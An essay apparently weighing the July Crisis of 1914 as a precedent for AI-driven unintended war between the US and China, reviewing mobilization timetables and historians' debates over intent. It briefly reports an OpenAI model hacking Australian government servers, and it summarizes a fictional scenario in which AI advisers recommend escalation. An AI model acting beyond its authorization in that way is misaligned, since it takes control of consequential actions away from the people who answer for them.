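# The July Crisis of 1914 as a warning about AI and unintended war

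## The crisis of July 1914 and the warning drawn from it for AI

Some writers on military AI warn that automated systems could escalate a crisis between the United States and China faster than leaders could think, leading to a war that neither government wanted. They cite the July Crisis of 1914 as a precedent. On one well-known account, war plans and railway timetables left Europe's leaders no time to stop the escalation.

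The July Crisis was the diplomatic crisis that began with an assassination in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 and ended with Britain's entry into the First World War on 4 August. In a foreign crisis, American policymakers tend to cite Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler. Scholars of international relations are more likely to cite July 1914, as the historian Francis Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), and much of their vocabulary is based on what they believe happened that summer.

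*Mobilization* means calling up reservists, equipping them and moving them by rail to the frontier on a fixed schedule. Escalation, the growth of a conflict, is *inadvertent* when one side acts deliberately without knowing that the act crosses a line that matters to the other. For example, a navy might jam a radar to protect its ships without knowing that the other side relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is *accidental* when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a malfunctioning drone opens fire. A state starts a *preemptive* war because it believes the enemy is about to attack, and a *preventive* war because it expects the enemy to be stronger later.

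### From Sarajevo to general war

By 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary faced an alliance of France and Russia. Britain leaned towards the alliance but had made no firm promise to fight. The powers had already been through crises over Morocco (1905–6 and 1911), Bosnia (1908–9) and the Balkans (1912–13) without going to war with one another. The timetable account is one explanation of why July 1914 ended differently.

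On 28 June Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Habsburg throne, and his wife Sophie. Princip belonged to a secret organization that wanted to separate Bosnia from Austria-Hungary, and senior Serbian officials, including the head of intelligence, knew of the plot. In Vienna the chief of the general staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted to crush Serbia. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted to avoid a war, and according to Gavin the argument lasted more than three weeks.

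Germany tipped the balance. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor assured Austria-Hungary of German support whatever it chose to do, a promise since known as the "blank check", and the Kaiser then left on holiday. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit, on terms that any sovereign state would have struggled to accept. Serbia accepted most of them and refused to let Austrian officials take part in an inquiry on Serbian soil. The rest followed quickly:

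- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- 30 July: Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilization.
- 31 July: Germany demanded that Russia halt its mobilization within twelve hours, and that France say within eighteen whether it would stay neutral.
- 1 August: Germany declared war on Russia. Germany and France both ordered general mobilization.
- 2 August: German troops entered Luxembourg, and Germany demanded free passage through Belgium.
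- 3 August: Belgium refused. Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded Belgium. Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality by treaty, declared war on Germany that night.

Historians still dispute who deserves most of the blame, and what the leaders knew and intended between 29 July and 1 August, but the pace of events is not in doubt. Austria-Hungary took 25 days after the assassination to deliver its ultimatum, and twelve days later five great powers were at war. If leaders ran short of time, they did so only in the last week or so of a crisis that had begun slowly.

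### Mobilization by rail and the German plan

European armies kept only part of their wartime strength in barracks. When the order to mobilize came, reservists reported to depots, collected uniforms and rifles, and joined their regiments, which trains then carried with their horses and guns to assigned stretches of the frontier. Staff officers had scheduled each train's departure in advance, because a line could carry only so many trains a day and a delay at one junction would hold up everything behind it. A general who wanted to send an army somewhere else needed a different timetable, and nobody could write one overnight. Gavin describes these movements as very rigid, and hard to reverse or alter once hundreds of thousands of men were on their way. Paul Ham is slightly more cautious in *War by train timetable*, writing that stopping the trains would have been difficult, "though not technically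 impossible".

Railways also gave an advantage to whichever country mobilized first. *Blundering to Armageddon* (2026), a review of two recent books on the danger of another world war, describes the lesson Europe took from 1870, when Prussia used its railways to rush a huge army to the front before the French were ready. A country that started late risked facing a complete enemy army with half of its own. Every country therefore knew that if one mobilized, its neighbours would have a strong reason to do the same.

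Germany had a harder version of this problem, since it expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its plan was named after Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff who drew up the original in 1905–6; his successor revised it several times. Most of the German army would go west and defeat France quickly, while a small force and the Austrians held off Russia. Trains would then carry the main army back across Germany to the east. The plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, so each day that Russia mobilized and Germany did not left Germany less time to beat France.

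Unlike the other powers' plans, the German plan also required the army to invade a neutral country within a week of mobilizing, which would start a war. France had fortified its border with Germany, so the German route to Paris ran through neutral Belgium and Luxembourg. The invading armies needed the railways and river crossings commanded by the Belgian fortress city of Liège, so German troops had to seize it within days of the mobilization order, before the Belgians could prepare its defence. A Russian or French army could mobilize and then wait behind its own border, at least for a while, as diplomats kept talking.

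Germany also had no current alternative, because in 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for sending the main army east against Russia. A quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia thus led to a German attack on Belgium, on the other side of the continent.

Railways also affected Germany's longer-term thinking. Russia was planning a large expansion of its network, and German leaders feared that within several years they would lose the advantage in speed on which their plan depended. Gavin reports the scholarly argument that this made the advantage a "wasting asset", which gave Germany a reason to fight in 1914 if war was coming anyway. That is a motive for preventive war, whereas the race to the frontier is a motive for preemptive war. The two have different implications for the warning about AI, because a leader racing to the frontier may sincerely wish the crisis would go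 away, while one who thinks war is better now than later has to some degree chosen it.

### The warning, step by step

The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the timetable account famous with the claim, as Ham reports it, that railway timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. The account was used to warn about new technology before the present interest in AI. During the Cold War, an essay in The New York Review of Books compared Europe's railways with the electronic early-warning and command systems of the American and Soviet nuclear forces, and suggested that "we may legitimately think of both as wiring". The main difference, according to the essay, was that the plans took two or three days to unfold in 1914 but could conceivably take as little as twenty minutes in a nuclear crisis.

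The AI version, assembled from the writers below, has five steps:

1. War plans and railway timetables took away the time in which Europe's leaders could have decided against war.
2. Belief in the offensive (scholars speak of a "cult of the offensive", the widespread conviction among European militaries that attackers had a large advantage over defenders) made waiting look fatal.
3. Leaders therefore got a war that they did not want.
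4. AI shortens the time for decisions and automates responses in the same way.
5. A crisis between the United States and China could therefore run out of control.

The first three claims are about 1914, and historians can check them against the documents. The fourth is about machines and the organizations that use them, and whether it is true depends largely on the words "in the same way". A technology could speed up war without tying a government to a plan it cannot stop, or without rewarding the side that strikes first.

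### Comparisons of 1914 with US-China rivalry

Many of the best-known comparisons between 1914 and the present concern rivalry, nationalism and poor judgment, with little or no role for AI. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, argued in a 2021 column for Project Syndicate that 1914 was a more worrying metaphor for US-China relations than the Cold War. The great powers had expected a short third Balkan war and, in a phrase Nye took from the historian Christopher Clark, "sleepwalked" into a long general one. Nye blamed nationalism, complacency after four decades without a great-power war in Europe, and an ambitious and confusing German policy. The scenario that worried him is one of inadvertent escalation and does not depend on military timetables or algorithms. In it, China blockades Taiwan or takes an offshore island, an incident between ships or aircraft kills people, the United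 States freezes Chinese assets, and both sides escalate further.

The Yale historian Odd Arne Westad makes the fullest recent case that the present resembles the years before 1914 in his book *The Coming Storm*. Asked on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Is 2026 the New 1914?* how the present year resembled 1912 or 1913, he answered, "In too many ways for comfort". His introduction to the book, which Macmillan published as *Warnings from History*, mentions AI once, alongside nuclear technology and space exploration, as a field in which great powers compete. He gives mobilization a part in the disaster, writing in a passage quoted in *Blundering to Armageddon* that the race to mobilize shrank the time for diplomacy "to a minimum". But the Publishers Weekly summary of *The Coming Storm* emphasizes bad choices, namely Germany's and Russia's failure to rein in the states they were backing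 and Britain's failure to make clear that it would fight.

AI comes up mostly in other people's writing about Westad. After his remark about mobilization, the reviewer in *Blundering to Armageddon* adds that nuclear weapons and AI could now shrink the time for diplomacy "from weeks to minutes". James Lindsay, who interviewed Westad for the podcast, drew out the lessons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, published in November 2026. He wrote that wars can begin without leaders necessarily choosing them, and that the speed of events in 1914 may matter even more today because "artificial intelligence increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach". Lindsay gave AI only that one sentence in an article about other things, and he did not say which decisions he meant. The same article has Westad describing Europeans who thought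 that if war was coming it had better come now, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a war that nobody wanted.

### Writers who connect 1914 to AI

The writers who spell out the connection are less prominent. Johnny Walker, a serving US submarine officer when he wrote *On Robots and the Guns of August* for the website War on the Rocks, warned against "using unmanned robots to grease the tracks that carry the nation to war". He cited the advocates of mobilization in August 1914 as people who had learned the consequences. He proposed designing and using unmanned systems mainly for deterrence and defence, although he conceded that many defensive systems would also be useful in an attack. Peter Harris, in *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II* (Country Squire, 2023), saw the mobilization trains as analogous to the dangers of AI, "though in a basic way". Roberts, in a personal blog post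 titled *AI*, likened mobilization to a software program and called Germany "a prisoner of its plans" once Russia had mobilized. All three pieces offer short analogies, and none examines the 1914 documents or a military AI system in detail.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote about both 1914 and AI until his death in 2023, and came close to presenting the first as a warning about the second. In *The Push for Peace*, a December 2022 essay about peace terms for Ukraine, he wrote that the strategies of Europe's alliances "had become linked by their respective schedules for mobilisation", and that no leader would have entered the war if he had foreseen the world of 1918. Many paragraphs later, he warned that autonomous weapons able to define and target their own threats were "in a position to start their own war". He did not connect the two passages or say that AI would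 repeat 1914.

His interviews differ on how AI relates to the comparison with 1914. According to Re: Russia (2023), he told The Economist in 2023 that the United States and China resembled the powers before the First World War because neither had much room for political concessions. In that summary, AI made matters worse, but the likeness to 1914 was the lack of room for compromise, not speed. Fortune (2023) quoted him citing AI as one reason the present differed from the historical pattern. Rivals of this type had historically been bound to fight, he said, but the present was "not a normal circumstance, because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence".

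Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, is an influential writer on war at machine speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he draws a comparison with stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse before a person can step in. He asks whether militaries could stumble into a "flash war" in the same way, with interactions so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. This comparison supports the claim that AI shortens decisions and automates responses, but it does not rely on the events of 1914. When Scharre discusses that period in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he cites the airplane, which in 1913 was used mostly for reconnaissance, to show how hard it is to foresee what a young technology will do.

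*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), a paper by three American officers, opens with a fictional flash war between China and the United States. A Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship in the South China Sea at 4.35 one morning. China's logistics, cyber and space systems, which are linked to an AI adviser, raise their own readiness. The American AI adviser interprets this as possible preparation for an attack and recommends a show of force, which US leaders order at 5.15. The Chinese adviser interprets that order as preparation for an American strike and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5.20, and by 6.24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions. Neither AI has authority to use lethal force, and human leaders approve every attack. As in the interlocking mobilizations of 1914, each side takes the other's precautions as evidence of attack.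 Because the scenario is fictional, it does not help in judging how likely such a chain of events would be.

A different fear is that a machine might act without human approval. Cory Alpert raised it in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), after news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. He wrote that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions "without a political decision behind them". 1914 is a poor precedent for this kind of accidental escalation, because monarchs and ministers had to authorize the mobilizations and declarations of war that spread the conflict.

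The closest thing to a scholarly test of the railway analogy is Gavin's comparison of railways with cyber weapons. He found that both compress the time available for decisions, and that political institutions may fail to keep up with either. He also found a large difference in visibility, because a state can prepare a cyber attack in secret and hide its origin, whereas everyone could see who was mobilizing by rail and where the trains were going. He judged the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit". Much military AI is also software, so the same difference probably applies to it.

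### Other lessons from the same year

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* compares AI to 1914 out of concern about overconfidence rather than lost time. Germany's leaders believed that their country's excellent railways and strong industry gave them a formula for quick victory, and a state that believes itself ahead in AI could come to believe the same. A war that began this way would be a deliberate gamble, and giving leaders more time to think would not obviously prevent it.

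The lesson Lieutenant General Michael Groen drew from 1914 was nearly the opposite of the warning's. Groen, a Marine intelligence officer who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was asked at a forum in November 2020 what worried him. "Let me start in 1914," he replied, as Breaking Defense reported. He was thinking of the cavalrymen who rode with lances against machine guns because their commanders, though they lived among trains, telephones and engines, had not thought through how industry would change the battlefield. He feared a modern equivalent, in which a headquarters briefs its commander from slides made the day before while the enemy uses AI to see and act at once. He wanted the American military to speed up its adoption of AI so that it could decide faster than an opponent.

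Groen's argument and the warning are both based on the premise that AI will speed up military decisions. Groen sees this as a reason to hurry, but a Chinese general who reasoned the same way would hurry too. Each side would then have to plan for an opponent that could act before a slower headquarters had finished its briefing.

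## What the historical record shows about timetables and intentions

The warning assumes that war plans left the leaders of 1914 no time to decide against war, and that they therefore got a war they did not want. English-speaking readers know both claims largely from two popular books, Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) and A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Time-Table* (1969).

### Tuchman, Taylor and Kennedy

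Tuchman wrote that Europe's leaders tried to back away at the last moment, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Her most memorable evidence is from Berlin on 1 August, when the Kaiser asked to send his army east instead of west and his chief of staff told him it was impossible. Taylor made the argument more general. According to Blackwell's synopsis, he named a flaw in the powers' war plans that made a general war unavoidable once something triggered it. He thought that each government had relied on its plans to frighten the others into giving way, and that Germany's plan then turned mobilization straight into invasion.

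Taylor's earlier books had explained the war differently, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. In 1945 he argued that Germany's elites had seen war as a solution to their problems at home. In *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* he blamed the generals' aggressive ambitions and the incompetence of the Kaiser and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

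Tuchman's account moves from the war plans to 1 August, leaving out most of July, when Vienna and Berlin decided what to do about Serbia. Because the reader first meets the leaders on 1 August, they naturally seem to have no time. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at UCLA, suggests that the story also appealed to people because it cleared the politicians of every country of blame. His is the main essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, a forum in which two other scholars dispute his reading of the documents.

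The book's most important reader was President John F. Kennedy, who read it in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert recalled in the memoir *Thirteen Days* that Kennedy did not want anyone to write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". In Robert's account, the president thought the leaders of 1914 had tumbled into war through stupidity, misunderstanding and wounded pride, and he wanted to leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to retreat. That lesson is at least as much about misjudgment as about schedules. Leaving an opponent room to retreat was probably good advice whether or not Tuchman was right, so its success in 1962 is not evidence for her account of 1914.

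### Fischer's case for German intent

The West German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted the war. In *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961) and *Krieg der Illusionen* (1969), he claimed that they decided in early July 1914 to use the assassination to start a continental war, and then managed the crisis so that Russia would take the blame. If he was right, the timetables were a means of carrying out a war that Germany's leaders had already chosen.

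On 8 December 1912, during the Balkan wars, the Kaiser met his military chiefs in what historians call the "war council". Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. The navy was not ready, and the Kaiser reluctantly accepted a delay. Fischer took the meeting as a decision to go to war within a couple of years, and wrote that Bethmann then set about preparing the nation psychologically. Trachtenberg checked the memorandum that Fischer cited as evidence. In it Bethmann told the service ministers that their armament proposals seemed "entirely unfeasible" at first glance, and forbade any press campaign for them. Fischer said in 1988 that he had never claimed that the council planned the war. The meeting is good evidence that Moltke wanted an early war, but poor evidence that the government had adopted a plan for one.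 John Röhl, a biographer of the Kaiser, has continued to defend a version of Fischer's view, and in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) he described July 1914 as a carefully laid plan.

Fischer's second piece of evidence was the "blank check" of 5 and 6 July. He argued that Berlin gave it knowing Russia would never let Austria-Hungary act unopposed. But according to a diary entry on the German leaders' discussion of 5 July, they generally thought Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. The foreign secretary, Gottfried von Jagow, argued similarly in a letter of 18 July that Russia was not ready to fight, so the war with Serbia could stay local. In Trachtenberg's reading, Fischer's paraphrase turned this into an argument for attacking Russia before it was ready. The promise to Austria establishes that German leaders accepted a risk of European war, but not that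 they aimed to start one.

The third document is the September Programme, a list of war aims that Bethmann approved on 9 September 1914. It called for a crippled France, a dependent Belgium and a customs union in central Europe under German leadership. Fischer saw it as a continuation of prewar German policy. But it dates from five weeks after the fighting began, when German armies had come close to Paris, and governments that expect to win tend to enlarge their aims. Sean McMeekin, whose work is discussed in *Russian War Guilt* (Claremont Review of Books), found a Russian counterpart from November 1914 that envisaged partitioning the Ottoman Empire. Neither list alone shows why a government went to war that summer.

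The motive for preventive war is the part of Fischer's case that survives. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", since the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. So even if the strongest reply to Fischer is right, German leaders gambled on a war, though they had not planned it long in advance. They were not confident of winning it quickly. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and he told Bethmann in late July 1914 that a European war would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe".

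### Clark and shared responsibility

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely, treating the war as the product of risky choices in several capitals, including Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris. Clark emphasizes Serbia's ambition to take in the Serbs of Austria-Hungary, Russia's support for Serbia, and the French backing that made Russian firmness possible. He quotes Serbia's envoy in Russia, who wrote home on 26 July that the crisis was a "splendid opportunity" to unify the Serbs and that an Austro-Hungarian attack was desirable.

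Trachtenberg adds evidence that some French leaders thought much as the Germans did. At the height of the crisis, General de Castelnau, the army's second most senior officer, wrote that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August, President Raymond Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as strong as before.

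The two critics in the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, call these parallels superficial. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, whereas France and Russia would have chosen peace and mobilized only because they thought war was days away. Schuker adds that talk of preventive war in France and Russia came mostly from soldiers, who had much less power than their German counterparts. Poincaré's remark does not settle the matter, since he made it after Germany had attacked.

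The main objection to Clark is that his wide view understates what Vienna and Berlin chose to do. Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, shows that Austria-Hungary had prepared its proclamation of war before it sent Serbia the ultimatum. He also records that Berlin turned down a British offer of mediation, and that on 26 July, four days before Russia ordered general mobilization, Moltke drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops through. The draft may have been a precaution, so its date alone does not prove that Germany had decided on war. It does show that the German army was considering a march through Belgium a week before Germany delivered the demand.

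The title of Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* has probably helped the warning about AI more than his argument has. He calls the leaders "watchful but unseeing", but in his book they calculate constantly. They took risks in the hope that someone else would give way, which is a different failing from having no time to think.

### The Russian orders of 29 and 30 July

On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization. That evening an officer was waiting at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg to send the order when the tsar, who had just received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser, cancelled it and allowed only a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. On the afternoon of 30 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, spent about an hour persuading him to change his mind again, and the general order went out early that evening.

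The generals had a technical argument against the tsar's compromise of partial mobilization. In an exchange reprinted in *Russian Mobilization*, the French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, asked a Russian official why they could not stop there. The official answered that partial mobilization would dislocate "the entire machinery of general mobilization", and that if Germany then joined in, Russia would be unable to defend its frontiers in Poland and opposite East Prussia. This is some of the best evidence for the timetable account, because a railway plan narrowed a ruler's choices.

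Yet the tsar had stopped the order for general mobilization the night before, when the telegraph operators were ready to send it. His chief of staff was so worried that the tsar might do so again that he told Sazonov he would smash his own telephone once the new order was out. The general had reason to fear that a person would interrupt the mobilization.

It is harder to say whether the Russians knew what the order would lead to. Luigi Albertini, the Italian newspaper editor who wrote the most detailed older study of the crisis, thought that Sazonov had misunderstood what mobilization implied. Sass (2014), in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, similarly writes that the tsar "unwittingly started the clock" on Germany's mobilization. There is some evidence for this view. Sazonov told the German ambassador on 29 July that mobilization in Russia was far from meaning war, and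 that the army could stand under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier.

That was true of the Russian army, but the danger lay in how Germany would respond. In "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (winter 1990–91), Trachtenberg argued that political leaders on both sides understood that a Russian general mobilization would lead to war. He defends the same conclusion in a later essay in Jervis and colleagues. Germany's need to move before Russia was ready was common knowledge. Turner likewise finds in *Russian Mobilization 1914* that the French and Russian staffs were well aware of the general outlines of the German plan. In November 1912 the Russian prime minister opposed military measures that the war minister wanted, because he thought they might well lead to war. On 29 July 1914 Bethmann warned Sazonov that if Russia's preparations went further, Germany would have to mobilize too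 and could hardly prevent a European war.

On 24 and 25 July, before Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, the Russian government approved preparatory steps that would let it mobilize faster later. It tried to hide these steps, so it probably didn't think they were harmless.

German leaders also knew what to expect. Trachtenberg found that when Bethmann told the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia's mobilization did not mean war, he was summarizing Sazonov's argument. He was also talking about the partial mobilization, since news of the general one reached Berlin only the next morning. Fischer had quoted the remark, in which Bethmann seemed to concede that Germany could have waited. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, had already pressed the chancellor to mobilize against Russia and accepted that this would probably bring in France. So three days before Germany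 went to war, Bethmann had a memorandum describing the chain of events that later writers call a trap.

Time pressure still mattered. Bethmann changed course when he learned of Russia's partial mobilization, and at about three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept negotiations. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was by then offering to secure Austria satisfaction at Serbia's expense. Russia's general mobilization cut these efforts short, an argument Trachtenberg calls "largely correct", but he adds that the military measures had also started the negotiations. Bethmann had held out for weeks because he thought Russia was bluffing, and he became serious about a settlement when he saw evidence that it was not. Copeland and Schuker doubt that he was serious even then, and see the German delays largely as an effort to put the blame on others.

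Some governments also gave up time deliberately. Soldiers cared a great deal about the schedules, but for several days politicians overruled them. According to 1914-1918-online, political leaders put looking like the victim ahead of the military advantage of a sudden strike. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray incident could make France seem the aggressor. In Berlin, Bethmann held back his impatient generals until Russia had mobilized, which helped persuade German socialists to support a war of defence.

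### The Kaiser's demand of 1 August

Tuchman relied on a scene that took place shortly after the Kaiser signed the German mobilization order. A telegram from the ambassador in London seemed to mean that Britain would keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. Grey had not said this, but officials in Berlin misread his vague words, as HistoryNet explains. The Kaiser was overjoyed and told Moltke to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the result would be "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies. The arrangements had taken a year to complete. Tuchman imagines him picturing a hopeless tangle of 11,000 trains that had been scheduled to pass over given stretches of track at ten-minute intervals.

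Moltke was describing a real difficulty, since troops who arrive without food or ammunition are little use. Austria-Hungary soon faced the same difficulty. According to Rauchensteiner, its chief of staff, Conrad, could stop or reroute his trains without much delay if he knew by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. He sent an army south against Serbia anyway, then found he needed it against Russia, and much of it reached that front late.

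The German general staff largely created the technical limit it faced on 1 August 1914 by dropping its eastern deployment plan in 1913. If it had kept the plan, Moltke would have had a second set of timetables to offer, though not necessarily a good strategy to go with them.

The obstacle to turning the army east may also have been less absolute than Moltke said. General von Staab, who ran the army's railway division, took Moltke's remark as a slur on his department and wrote a book after the war to refute it. He calculated that he could have sent four of the seven German armies east by the middle of August. According to HistoryNet, the railway staff practised rerouting every year, and Moltke never asked Staab whether it could be done. Staab had a reputation to defend, and his plan was never tested against an enemy or with a French army waiting in the west. His figures do not prove that the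 turn would have worked, but they suggest that "it cannot be done" was partly a judgment about strategy, which Moltke presented as a fact about railways.

The Kaiser did manage to halt the division that was about to enter Luxembourg that evening, by having an order telephoned to it. Later that night a telegram from King George V made clear there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

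In this scene, the Kaiser was asking to fight Russia alone, and Germany declared war on Russia that same day. People who cite the scene as a lost chance for peace tend to overlook this. Had the British offer been real, the missing timetable could have lost Europe the chance of a smaller war, but it did not force war on a ruler who was trying to avoid one altogether.

### Zuber and the Schlieffen Plan

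Terence Zuber, a former US Army officer, has argued since 1999 that there never was a Schlieffen Plan. He contends that Schlieffen's memorandum used divisions Germany did not have to argue for a larger army. In his account, German officers claimed after the war that the memorandum was a plan for victory that Moltke had spoiled, which spared them from explaining their defeat on the Marne in 1914. The debate that followed was long, and Zuber's summary of it runs to 77 pages.

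Terence Holmes, Robert Foley, Gerhard Groß and Annika Mombauer have all replied to Zuber at length and reject his thesis. Holmes, the first to answer him in print, thinks he is too rigid, as Connecticut in World War I's *Guest Posts* reports. Mombauer's reply matters most for the warning. In a passage quoted in Connecticut in World War I's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*, she concludes that the debate has "very little consequence" for what historians know about the war's origins. That seems right, because the dispute is about what Schlieffen intended in 1905 and how far his ideas bound his successor. Moltke's armies deployed in August 1914 to march through Belgium, whatever the plan is called. If Zuber were right, German planners would have been less bound by a single inherited scheme than the timetable account implies.

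### How much speed explains

If Tuchman and Taylor were right, the warning's account of 1914 would need little change, and the remedy would be to slow things down and give leaders more than one plan. On Fischer's reading, extra days would mostly have given Berlin longer to arrange for Russia to take the blame. The leaders Clark describes might have used the time well, or might have kept waiting for one another to back down, as they had for most of July. Trachtenberg argues that the danger of war also finally made governments willing to bargain. This complicates the case for simply slowing a crisis down, because governments may have less reason to settle once the danger is removed.

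Historians can agree that leaders made decisions even if they disagree about Germany's guilt. Williamson, in *The Origins of WWI*, writes that the war began when Serbia, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Germany decided that war, or the risk of it, was acceptable. If they roughly knew what would follow, a shortage of time was not the main cause. Gavin writes that "Railways did not cause World War I" and attributes the war to political rivalries. He accepts that railways and other new military capabilities made governments more willing to gamble, because they encouraged hopes of a short and decisive war.

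The timetable account is strongest for the two days between Bethmann's telegram to Vienna and Germany's declaration of war on Russia. A slower German plan might have let those last negotiations continue. Even so, Trachtenberg finds it "astonishing" how little thought any government had given to the terms of a settlement. Although the governments had had a month to try, none had worked out how to satisfy Austria-Hungary while leaving Serbia independent.

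## Whether an advantage in moving first causes war, and whether AI creates one

Leaders who knowingly risk war may think waiting is more dangerous. A state has a *first-move advantage* if it expects to do better in a war by striking or mobilizing first than by going second. *Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first. The warning about AI rests on the assumptions that belief in the offensive made the crisis of 1914 unstable, and that AI could do the same to a crisis between the United States and China.

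### From belief in the offensive to war

Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that a perceived advantage in attacking first helped cause the war in 1914. Rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened defenders, as several wars since the 1860s had shown, but many European officers believed that attackers had gained the advantage. Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme Allied commander, offered a proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but Foch ignored that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders lie in a trench.

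If attacking is easy, a small advantage in numbers wins a lot of territory, and an army that mobilizes a day or two early briefly has that advantage. Each general staff therefore wants to mobilize before the other does. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russia's minister of agriculture warned of "a certain catastrophe" if his country waited.

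Van Evera says the incentive to go first depends on how secretly a state can mobilize or attack, how far its head start shifts the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory the new ratio lets it take or hold. If any of these is zero, the incentive disappears. Secrecy matters because a rival can answer a mobilization as soon as it notices it. The Russians had some reason to worry about a secret mobilization, since Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia, on the Russian border, in 1912 without their noticing. In 1914 Sazonov apparently hoped that Russia could mobilize in secret too, but the German ambassador came to the Russian foreign ministry with one of the red posters announcing the call-up.

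Van Evera calculates that moving first could gain a state at most two to four days, because governments usually saw signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. Germany, for instance, answered Russia's general mobilization within about 19 hours. Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure".

Van Evera makes a stronger case that belief in the offensive encouraged preventive war. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, which would terrify Germany only if a larger army could break through German defences. That belief therefore made a gradual shift in power look like a reason to fight before it was too late. Van Evera thinks German leaders probably preferred peace to a world war that included Britain, but that they preferred a war against France and Russia alone to peace,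 as long as Austria-Hungary joined in and the German public believed the cause was just. On his reading, Germany wanted a smaller war than the one it got, although the theory is often cited to explain how states stumble into war.

The same belief encouraged secrecy, even within governments. German planners kept the surprise attack on Liège secret from Bethmann, and perhaps from the Kaiser, so the chancellor managed the crisis without knowing how soon after mobilization German troops would enter Belgium.

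Van Evera also traces the rigidity of the war plans to belief in the offensive. Russian officers had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. He admits that there is little direct evidence of why, but infers that they thought such a plan too dangerous to use and did not want civilian leaders to be tempted by it. The German staff could have kept an older plan for a limited attack in the east and a defence in the west. If he is right, the railways made the plans hard to change, but the planners' beliefs explain why there were so few.

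### Why the generals preferred to attack

In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that soldiers might believe in attack despite the evidence because it serves the interests of their armies. As Scott Sagan (1986) summarizes the argument in *1914 Revisited*, offensive plans justify larger forces and budgets, bring prestige, and give officers more freedom from civilian control. They also make planning easier for a staff that has to schedule thousands of trains, because the attacker chooses where and when the fighting starts and the enemy has to improvise.

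Snyder's book *The Ideology of the Offensive* adds that planners oversimplified problems that were too complicated to analyse fully. A military doctrine can therefore be destabilizing even when the weapons favour defence, so studying AI technology alone will not show how armed forces will plan to use it.

### Objections from alliances and from German pessimism

Sagan thinks these explanations leave out politics. Russia could not protect Serbia by defending its own frontier, so it needed a plan to attack Austria-Hungary. France needed to attack Germany to relieve Russia, and Germany needed to attack Russia to relieve Austria-Hungary. When France adopted a defensive strategy between the wars, it had no good way to help its eastern European allies against Hitler. Sagan also considers the German plan less foolish than Van Evera does, since it avoided the French fortresses and brought an army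 close to Paris. Van Evera thinks the army got that far only because the French were occupied with a foolish attack of their own.

Sagan accepts that defensive plans would have reduced the incentive to preempt in 1914, but thinks they would also have weakened the deterrence that protected allies. An offensive plan that reassures an ally can also frighten an enemy. Van Evera points out that Grey, in London, could not ask Russia to prepare only its own defence because Russia had no purely defensive preparations to make. The United States has a similar problem in Asia, because the forces it would send across the Pacific to defend an ally could also attack China.

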